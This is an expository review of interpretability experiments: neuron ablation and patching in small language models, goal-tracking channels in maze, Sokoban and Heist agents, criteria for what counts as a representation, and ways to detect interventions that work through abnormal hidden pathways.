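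The demonstration prompted Ömer Tekin Yavuz to write *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), about questions such a result leaves open, such as whether four neurons would have been enough, or a completely different four. Goodfire's public account also doesn't specify how the neurons were removed, so it is unclear which replacement values produced "Simba".

Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-weight model into memory and did not test Goodfire's neurons. He ran similar experiments on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing 12 neurons at a time and measuring all 4,096 subsets. He used the usual definition of a neuron and overwrote the neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

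### A group that passes the usual checks

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He selected 12 neurons from two layers. Six had the largest measured effects when he zeroed them individually. The other six had the next-highest gradient estimates, which gave neurons with weak individual effects a chance to be included.

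Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random ones had no effect. Zeroing the same 12 lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions that had not been used to select them. The effects of zeroing single neurons predicted the effects of zeroing larger sets almost perfectly, and no pair showed a detectable interaction.

When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by no more than about 1 percent, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing them with their average over other questions had no effect either. Yet by the usual standards, these neurons look like a group for answering questions about capitals.

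The neurons supply a nearly constant value, and the model gives weaker answers when zeroing removes it. Resampling changes that value very little. A neuron's activation typically had a size of 2.53, but it typically differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12, or about 5 percent. If the effect is proportional to the change, resampling should have about 5 percent of the effect of zeroing, or 1.3 percent of the margin.

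The right letter is sometimes A and sometimes B, so that value cannot itself favour the right answer and must instead support a later step that separates the two letters. The same neuron had the largest single effect for all ten questions, both before and after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

Resampling can only test for content that varies among the chosen inputs. All of these questions had the same format, so a neuron that represents the multiple-choice format would have the same value on each, and resampling would not detect it. The result is evidence that these neurons don't represent Paris or the letter A, but they may still represent something that all the questions share.

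### From "Scar" to "Simba"

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model must identify Simba (the bridge) and then Scar (the answer). He tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They answered the separate steps almost perfectly but combined them correctly on only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions as first phrased. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer.

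Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. For each one, he copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The margin compares the correct answer with the bridge, so a flip means the model now prefers the bridge.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the chosen neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
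| Generated text starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fall in margin, as a multiple of the clean margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7, so it did more than damage the original answer. For comparison, Yavuz selected a separate group of neurons for each question based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing lowered the answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the bridge's by 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the bridge's logit by only 0.5.

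Zeroing neurons could still change Qwen3-1.7B's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". These models tend to answer with the bridge when they fail, so the bridge, here "Simba", can become the output simply because the right answer has become weaker. The output "Simba" in Goodfire's demonstration is therefore not enough to show what the 18 neurons contained.

Yavuz also gave the patched neurons values from an unrelated two-step question. These values contained no information about Simba, yet they typically lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent of its clean value, about half as much as the matching values did. Part of the patching effect is therefore disruption that occurs even without the right bridge.

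The neurons were nevertheless specific to their question. When he repeated the patching on other phrasings of the same question, the 4,095 non-empty subsets ranked almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. He then patched the same neurons on a different two-step question, using values from that question's own first step, and the margin fell by only 9 to 18 percent. The capital-city neurons, by contrast, had worked equally well on new questions. Broad transfer may mean that neurons contribute something generic, even though it can look like a strength in a causal result.

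### More than one set can be enough

Switching a model's answer to the bridge rarely required patching all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, patching four was enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Across all the flipped questions, the smallest sufficient set had between one and eight neurons, with a median of four in Qwen3-1.7B and two in the other models.

Yavuz found two sufficient sets with no neuron in common for 3 of the 10 flipped questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. He identified them from the margins and did not check what text each set would produce. Méloux and colleagues had already shown that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour in small networks trained on toy tasks.

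Whether two separate sets exist depends partly on the clean margin, *m*₀. Each set has to lower the margin by more than *m*₀, so if effects added exactly and no neuron raised the margin, the whole group would have to lower it by more than 2*m*₀. The whole group typically lowered it by only 1.5 to 1.9 times *m*₀. Some separate pairs must exist because the neurons' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their single effects, which lets half the group achieve more than half the full effect.

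Separate sufficient sets were less common when the model was more confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B, so the exact contrast may not replicate. But if he had recorded only flips, he might have mistaken a difference in confidence for a difference in how the models store facts.

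On average, a subset's effect was about 80 percent of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction, but many interactions too small to detect could add up to the missing fifth. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so if the shortfall were spread evenly, each pair would account for about 0.4 percent of the full effect. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it exceeded 5 percent of the full effect or three times the measurement noise, whichever was larger.

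All of these sets come from 12 neurons that Yavuz chose in advance, so other sufficient sets may exist elsewhere in the model. His selection also favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could miss backup neurons that matter only when others are disabled.

Disrupting a larger model's answers may require changing larger groups of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. It is easier to disrupt a small model's answer to a two-step question that it can barely answer. For subject–verb agreement, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour.

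Model size also affects how many neurons are active in ordinary use. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5 percent versus 37.9 percent), but about twenty times as many in total. A group of 12 neurons is therefore a much smaller share of the neurons a large model uses.

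### What each control can establish

The results for the two groups that Yavuz chose by zeroing depend heavily on the comparison. The percentages measure the fall in the margin relative to its clean value.

| Values written into the chosen neurons | Capital questions, Qwen3-0.6B | Two-step questions, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 27% | 131% |
| Values from other questions | About 0% | 137% |

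Overwriting either group had a far larger effect than overwriting random neurons, so that control could not distinguish the two groups. It shows only that the effect depends on which neurons the experimenter overwrites. Even this is easy to show when the experimenter has chosen the neurons for their large effects on the same prompt, because the random neurons were not selected that way. Testing the chosen group on new prompts is fairer, and the capital-city group passed that test too.

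Resampling separates the groups because it keeps each neuron near its usual range and changes only what varies between questions. A large effect shows that this variation matters, but not what information the neurons carry. They might carry the answer, or the wrong values might disrupt a later step. To test for particular information, an experimenter has to predict the new answer before inserting the values, then compare the result with the effect of values that should not produce that answer. Yavuz's patching produced the predicted bridge in most cases, but mismatched values also had a large effect, so only part of the fall in the margin is evidence that the neurons carry the bridge.

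The replacement values can also come from a written description of the neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Goodfire's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a model simulate the token-by-token activity of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from written descriptions. When the neurons were strongly active, the simulated values reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablation. This tests more than whether a description fits the texts that activate a neuron, because the description has to predict values that the rest of the model can use.

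Qin and colleagues compared their critical neurons with random ones, but did not try replacing the neurons' values with resampled or average ones. Those tests would take little compute, since most of their sets contain fewer than 15 neurons. If the neurons supply a large constant, much as the capital-city neurons supply a small one, replacing each neuron's value with its average at the same token position should leave perplexity almost unchanged. If perplexity still rose a thousandfold, the models would depend on how these values vary from text to text, and the size of the values alone would not explain the result.

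## Channels that track a goal in game-playing agents

In a convolutional network that plays a game on a grid, each channel is a map of the board. An experimenter can check what a channel represents by moving one object and seeing whether the active spot in the channel follows it. She can also write a false position into the channel and see where the agent goes. Checking what a language model's neurons represent is much harder, because it is often unclear what to compare them with.

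### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through random mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding the mouse for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. The network receives the whole maze as a small colour image, has no memory, and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for doing nothing.

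When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes fork, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. It did so more often when the cheese was close to the fork or to the top right corner, and a simple classifier using three such distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes. Any edit to a cheese channel therefore competes with the mouse's learned tendency to head for the corner.

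A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found by eye that the positive activations of 11 channels moved with it.

They then resampled these channels, the same kind of test that showed no effect for the capital-city neurons. In one version, the new values came from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place, and in the other, from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the first version should change nothing. In 200 mazes, the first version changed the most likely action at the fork in 11 percent of cases, and the second in 40 percent.

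The 11 percent shows that the channels also carry something else that affects the mouse's choices. The 40 percent counts any change of action, whether or not the mouse turned towards the new position. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse turned towards new positions near the top right and ignored those far away.

They also measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average across all the free squares of 30 mazes. As a control, they resampled 11 other channels chosen at random.

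| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels were sensitive to the cheese's location. But 70 percent of their average effect remained when the cheese had not moved, which is high for channels thought to track only that location. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects in general. Averaging over all squares may also understate the role of the cheese, since in most corridors the sensible move is the same wherever the cheese is.

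Perturbing a single channel has a smaller effect. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in a blog post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, resampled channel 55 alone, which changed action probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent with it elsewhere. That gap is about a third as large as the gap for all 11 channels. Setting channel 55 to zero reliably but only slightly weakened the mouse's tendency to seek cheese, as expected if the other ten channels still carry the cheese's position.

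### Steering the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues steered the mouse by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square, and leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

Their measure of success is an average probability per step. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the start to any target. If that route takes *t* steps, the score is

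$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where π(*a*_i | *s*_i) is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at step *i*. A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2.

In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the edit to channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all possible targets. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised the average to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, though Mini and colleagues show this only as a heat map, without an average. This better result suggests that the network also receives the position of the cheese through channels they did not identify.

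These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step route without a mistake only 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time, so a small gain per step can double the chance of a perfect walk. The share of mazes in which the mouse reaches the target may be much higher, because it can make a wrong turn and still arrive. Some of the score also comes from the mouse's existing tendency to walk towards squares near the top right.

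The edit fails mostly for targets far from the route to the top right corner. When the researchers edited seven of the channels together, the score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it, which is not far above random choice. The score also fell as mazes got larger, but at every distance it was higher with the edit than without it. In the discussion under the blog post, the team roughly estimated that the edit would succeed about 50 percent of the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14 percent for the bottom right.

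This pattern is only weak evidence against the channels carrying the cheese's position, because the mouse often ignores real cheese in the same places. The difference between the effects of the edits and of real cheese on the mouse is a better measure of what the 11 channels leave out.

Editing the whole layer had a more complete effect. With the mouse at its starting square, Mini and colleagues recorded all 32,768 activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference throughout the mouse's walk. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork, and the mouse often behaved exactly as if the cheese were not there. The same difference also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the difference had no effect. This would make sense if the activations represent whether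 there is cheese at a given place, since strengthening the signal would change little when the network already detects the cheese. If they set how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese, adding the difference should have increased the attraction.

### A channel for going up

Later in 2023, another researcher examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, using pairs of mazes in which moving a single wall changes the direction of the route to the cheese. The activations of channel 121 summed to about 36 when the route led up, and to no more than about 10 when it led in another direction.

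In mazes like those used for training, a total above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was outside the top right region, a total above 30 no longer reliably indicated that the cheese was up, but the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time, usually away from the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for going right. When its total was above 30 at a fork in these unfamiliar mazes, the cheese was to the right only 33 percent of the time, but the mouse went right 98 percent of the time.

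On the training mazes, "the cheese is up" and "go up" are almost impossible to tell apart as descriptions of the channel, because the mouse nearly always goes to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, "go up" is the better description. Someone who labelled the channel using only mazes like the training ones would therefore have had strong evidence for the wrong label.

To test what the channel does, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent with the channel unchanged. In about 16 percent of the mazes, the mouse found the cheese only with the channel set to zero, and in about 4 percent, only with it unchanged. Zero is a reasonable replacement value because the channel is often close to zero in normal runs.

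The result is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but weaker evidence that it causes the pull towards the corner. Going up is usually a mistake when the cheese is at the bottom, so weakening any upward push should help the mouse find it. A useful comparison would be to zero the channel in mazes where the cheese is up but the corner is to the right, since the mouse should then find the cheese less often.

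The cheese channels halfway through the network follow the cheese wherever it is, but these late channels often point to the corner. The network may lose the cheese's position somewhere between the two layers. Other channels in the middle layer could also make the late channels point to the corner, for example by carrying the corner's position.

### Channels that hold a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well and found channels that record future moves. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right.

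The network has three layers with memory, each with 32 channels, and runs through them three times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned routes of the boxes or the player. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store both pushes separately when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

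The labels were tested by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and letting the network recompute the channels' values from the current view.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels. This test measures only how much the network depends on a channel's memory. The 37 other channels include those for the next move, which the network recomputes each time, so erasing their memory does little harm. But overwriting them changed the player's action to a chosen one in about 99 percent of cases.

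Overwriting the path channels for boxes changed the next move as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for editing along directions that earlier work had found in the same network using probes. For the player's own path, the success rates were 53.2 percent with the channels and 20.7 percent with the probe directions. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 53.2 percent rate is low partly because the player's path channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included both kinds of moves.

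Researchers can also write plans into the network to test which one it follows. In one puzzle, they gave it two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 moves long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two squares short, it chose the shorter. It seems to follow whichever plan is complete first. This usually leads to short routes, because the network extends its plans only a few squares at a time.

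An automatic labelling method also identified similar channels in four networks trained from different starting weights, but its labels only partly matched the researchers' own. This makes the path channels less likely to be an accident of one training run, though all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

### One set of channels for several targets

In 2026, researchers at the University of Cape Town studied Heist, a game with several objects to reach instead of the maze's one. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before reaching a gem. The researchers expected to find separate channels for each object, but the five-layer network they trained mostly used the same channels for all of them.

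The player was made to walk the same route each time, with each object placed in turn at the end of the same corridor. Within a channel, the average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in the third and fourth layers, but its overall level differed between objects. The level seemed to indicate which object was there.

Adding a constant to every activation in a layer changed which object the player pursued. In a maze without locks, the player normally went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout the fourth layer made it go to the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52 percent of the time. In the second layer, adding only 0.3 made it go to the red key 75 percent of the time. The researchers could not predict which constant would select which object, so a layer's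 overall activation level is probably not a simple code for the target.

A better explanation seems to be that these channels mark the regions where the player still has something to do. Activations were strongly negative in those regions and moved close to zero as the player collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Setting the activations to zero in some regions made the player go elsewhere in every test, whichever object was there. Adding a constant to a whole layer may work by making the game look further advanced than it is, though this wouldn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the player to the red key.

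Searching only for channels whose peaks follow the green key would have missed a signal in this network that is negative and shared among objects. The detailed results come mainly from one stage of one training run, so it is unclear how common this arrangement is.

Language models that play grid games may be harder to redirect in this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports patching GPT-OSS-20B, one layer at a time, with activations from runs in which the goal or the agent had moved. The chosen action did not change in any of 456 runs. It also stayed the same in all 144 control runs, where it was supposed to, but little can be concluded from this because the patching never changed an action in the other runs either. The model may still hold the goal's original position elsewhere, since a transformer can read it again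 from the prompt in any layer.

### Do the cheese channels represent the cheese?

The answer depends partly on what "represent" means. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. They concern a component's pattern of activations *h* over a range of inputs, and a property *Z* of those inputs:

1. Information: *h* carries information about *Z*.
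2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for *h* to misrepresent *Z* on some input.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The examples are language models, but Harding means the argument to apply to neural networks more widely.

There is a test for each criterion. For information, an experimenter trains a probe to predict *Z* from *h*. The information that *h* carries is

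$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once *h* is known. A probe's expected loss is never below the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that *h* is informative. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, the initial uncertainty is 6.6 bits, and a probe with an average loss of 1 bit shows that *h* carries at least 5.6 of them.

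To test whether the network uses information about *Z*, the experimenter alters *h* so that probes become less certain about *Z*, while probes for every other property give the same predictions as before. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. To test whether *h* misrepresents *Z*, she alters *h* so that the probes' predictions of *Z* move closer to the truth, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, *h* had misrepresented *Z* on that input.

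The cheese channels meet the information criterion well. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and saw the activations follow it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across mazes that differ in many ways. However, they judged this by eye, and a probe would show how precisely the channels locate the cheese. It is also unclear whether the channels detect cheese specifically. The only other object in a maze is the mouse, so a detector for anything small and yellow would produce the same maps. Training the agent in mazes that also contain a yellow object that never brings a reward could distinguish the two possibilities.

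The resampling results support the use criterion but fall short of Harding's test, because replacing whole channels changes everything they carry. Even with the cheese in the same place, 11 percent of actions changed, which shows that the channels' other contents matter. This same-place version serves as a rough control, and the difference between 11 and 40 percent is reasonable evidence that the network uses the position of the cheese.

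But changing the mouse's actions does not necessarily make it worse at its task of reaching the cheese, and the criterion is about task performance. Zeroing channel 55 comes closer to testing that, but the effect was slight and the researchers judged it from plots. Subtracting the cheese difference had a large effect and often left the rest of the mouse's behaviour intact, but it altered all 128 channels, so it does not show that the 11 were responsible. A better test would ablate all 11 and count how often the mouse still reached the cheese.

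A reader of the blog post objected that channel 55, which Turner and colleagues had described as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, might simply encode where the cheese is. The team replied that different cheese channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. They added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple computations like the ones these channels perform.

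The reader's description seems safer. In the paper's opening example, channel 55 peaks on the cheese while the mouse heads for the top right, so the channel can mark the cheese's position without the mouse being drawn to it. Harding's criteria do not require more than this, since a network can use a record of where something is even if that record doesn't determine how attractive it is. Training a mouse to avoid cheese in mazes of a certain colour would help test this description, because a channel for position should peak on the cheese in both kinds of maze, while a channel for attraction should not.

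The evidence is thinnest for misrepresentation. Setting an activation to +5.5 creates a false position, and the mouse often acts on it, so the later layers can clearly use false information. This may be enough to show that misrepresentation is possible in principle. But the experimenter caused the error, and Harding wants the concept to explain a system's own failures.

A natural case would be a maze where the channels peak in the wrong place and the mouse goes there. The test would be whether moving the peak to the real cheese sends the mouse to it. The known failures are different because the channels can already peak at the cheese when the mouse passes it and heads for the corner, so the peak does not need correcting.

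Channel 121 looks like a better candidate, because it is often active when the cheese is not up and the mouse does better without it. But zeroing the channel removes its signal instead of correcting it, and whether the signal was wrong depends on how the channel is labeled. If the channel stands for "the cheese is up", it misrepresents many unfamiliar mazes. If it stands for "go up", it is a bad instruction, not a false representation. The three criteria can test a proposed content but don't determine which content to propose.

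Harding accepts that representation comes in degrees, and that the threshold for calling something a representation depends on what one wants to explain. Saying that the channels represent the position of the cheese helps explain why the mouse changes direction when an experimenter moves the active spot, but it is much less useful for explaining why the mouse so often goes to an empty corner.

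## Interventions that succeed by a route the network does not normally use

When Mini and colleagues steered the mouse by raising one activation in channel 55, the other cheese channels kept their original values. That combination probably wouldn't occur in any maze, so the later layers may not have processed it as they process the activations that real cheese produces.

An intervention can produce the predicted result and still mislead the experimenter, because the new values may activate a part of the network that is idle on ordinary inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such unusual states are by testing three popular methods on Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping values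 along a learned direction. All three produced states that differed from ordinary ones by more than ordinary states differ from each other. This difference matters only when the unusual part of the state changes the output by a route that ordinary inputs do not use.

### Mixing two ordinary states

Overwriting a channel can take a network out of its ordinary region even when the new value is perfectly ordinary. Suppose a layer has two channels with one number each, and the ordinary states for some class fill a disc with centre *c* and radius *r*. Take two of these states, *c* + *u* and *c* + *v*, and build a hybrid from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its distance from the centre is

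$$\sqrt{u_1^2+v_2^2}$$

If *u* = (*r*, 0) and *v* = (0, *r*), the two original states lie on the edge of the disc and the hybrid lies at *c* + (*r*, *r*). The hybrid is *r*√2 from the centre, about 41 percent further than the most distant ordinary states. Yet each of its coordinates is within its normal range, so checking the channels one at a time would not detect that the hybrid is outside the disc.

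Grant and colleagues extend the proof to almost every other shape. If every swap between ordinary states gives another ordinary state, then swapping one coordinate at a time can build any combination of ordinary values, so the region must contain all of these combinations. If the region also has no gaps or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Swaps are safe only if any ordinary value of one channel can occur with any ordinary values of the others, which is rarely true of channels computed from the same pixels.

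The proof shows that some hybrids leave the region, but not how many. For two states drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the chance that a hybrid falls outside it is about 9.5 percent. The chance would be much higher for two strongly correlated channels, because their ordinary states form a thin diagonal strip and most swaps produce a state outside it.

### A unit that ordinary inputs never switch on

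A small example from the same paper shows how an unusual state can produce the right answer in the wrong way. A state of four numbers feeds three ReLU units:

$$a_1=\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$

$$a_2=\text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\qquad a_3=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of ordinary input. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

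| State | *h* | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

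Both interventions count as successes if we look only at the answers. But the first intervention depends entirely on the third unit, which is inactive for every ordinary input. The second intervention uses the first unit, as ordinary A inputs of the first kind do.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states and checking whether the effect survives. In this example it does not, which they take as confirmation that the success came from leaving the ordinary region. But the check is too strict here. It moves both altered states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two kinds of A, which the network does not classify as A because all three units output zero there. The check therefore rejects the second success along with the first. They also recommend recording which units switch on, which separates the two cases correctly.

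A hidden unit can also change answers that the experiment never tested. In an extended version of the example, a third class, C, gets its score from *a*₃ plus a signal from the context. In an ordinary state, the network answers C only when the signal exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. After the alteration to the first kind of B, a signal of 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tried only contexts with signals weaker than 0.75 would miss this change.

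### Clean and adversarial channels in one run

Adversarial Intervention copies some channels from an attacked run into a clean one, creating a hybrid of clean and adversarial channels. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 16 maps of 1,024 positions each, or 16,384 numbers, all computed from the 3,072 numbers of an image. Before any nonlinear function is applied, the layer is linear, so an image could produce the hybrid only if a single change to the clean image's pixels altered the swapped channels exactly as the attack does and left every other channel untouched. No such change exists unless the kernels are related in some special way. The hybrid therefore typically matches no image, clean or adversarial.

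The hybrid is close to the clean state. It contains only some of the attack's changes, so it is no further away than the fully attacked state. This limits how unusual the hybrid can be but does not rule out a hidden pathway.

A hybrid with the attack's values in three channels and clean values in the others can directly test whether those three channels are enough to break the network. The unusual part of the hybrid is also harmless if later layers ignore it. For a weight matrix *W* and a change *v* with *Wv* = 0, *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so *v* has no effect after that matrix. But a failure in the hybrid doesn't establish that the real attack causes its failures through those three channels, because the hybrid might fail in a way that neither the clean nor the attacked image does.

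Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how this could happen with a single channel. The output is

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$$

and the sign of *y* determines the answer. On every ordinary input *h*₁ equals *h*₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends on *h*₃ and *h*₄. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and *y* = 1; another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and *y* = −1. Copying only *h*₂ from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* = −1, so the answer flips. Copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ together changes nothing. The flip comes from breaking the balance between two channels that ordinarily have no net effect. They consider exact balances like this unlikely in practice, but channels that partly cancel could cause a milder version of the same error.

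Coppola and Lee could look for such cases with the runs their procedure already makes. They could check whether any later units are active in the hybrid run but inactive in both the clean and the fully attacked run, and whether the failure disappears when those units are held at zero. They could also check whether the hybrid gives the same wrong class as the full attack, since a different wrong class would suggest a different route.

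### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows for certain which interventions on a trained network succeed for the right reason, so methods for identifying them are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose a verb ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") or a pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he").

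Each planted unit computes

$$a=\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x-b)$$

where *x* is the input to an MLP block after the point of intervention, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly more than the largest value that *u* · *x* reaches on any prompt in the test set. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model answers them as before. If an intervention pushes *x* further along *u* than any prompt does, the unit switches on and shifts the margin between the two answers.

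Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. In one version, the units wrote directly to the output. In the others, the units drove one existing neuron, 64 existing neurons, or 128 that were each kept within their normal range, so that only the combination was abnormal. The researchers labeled each successful intervention by repeating it with the planted units switched off. If the predicted answer disappeared, the success had depended on the hidden pathway.

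They then compared ways of detecting these wrong-route successes without switching anything off. The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detection method | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway visible only in combinations |
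|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers towards ordinary patterns, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, distance from ordinary states was worse than guessing at detecting wrong-route successes in every model, because those successes were closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen think that a planted pathway lets a small, normal-looking push change the answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. This may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, since a weaker pathway would need a bigger push. A more basic flaw is that distance also counts movement in directions that later layers ignore. In a small artificial network, setting the distance threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the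 harmful cases also flagged at least 93 percent of the harmless ones.

### Clamping the later neurons

The better method looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, the experimenter records its normal range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. She then repeats the intervention, forcing every neuron back into that range, one layer after another. The score is

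$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;M-M_{\text{clamped}}\big)}{\text{typical margin on ordinary prompts}}$$

where *M* is the margin in favour of the answer the intervention produced. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If an intervention produces a margin of 4, clamping cuts it to 1 and ordinary margins are typically 3, the score is 1. The method needs no knowledge of where a hidden pathway is, and a change that later layers ignore scores zero.

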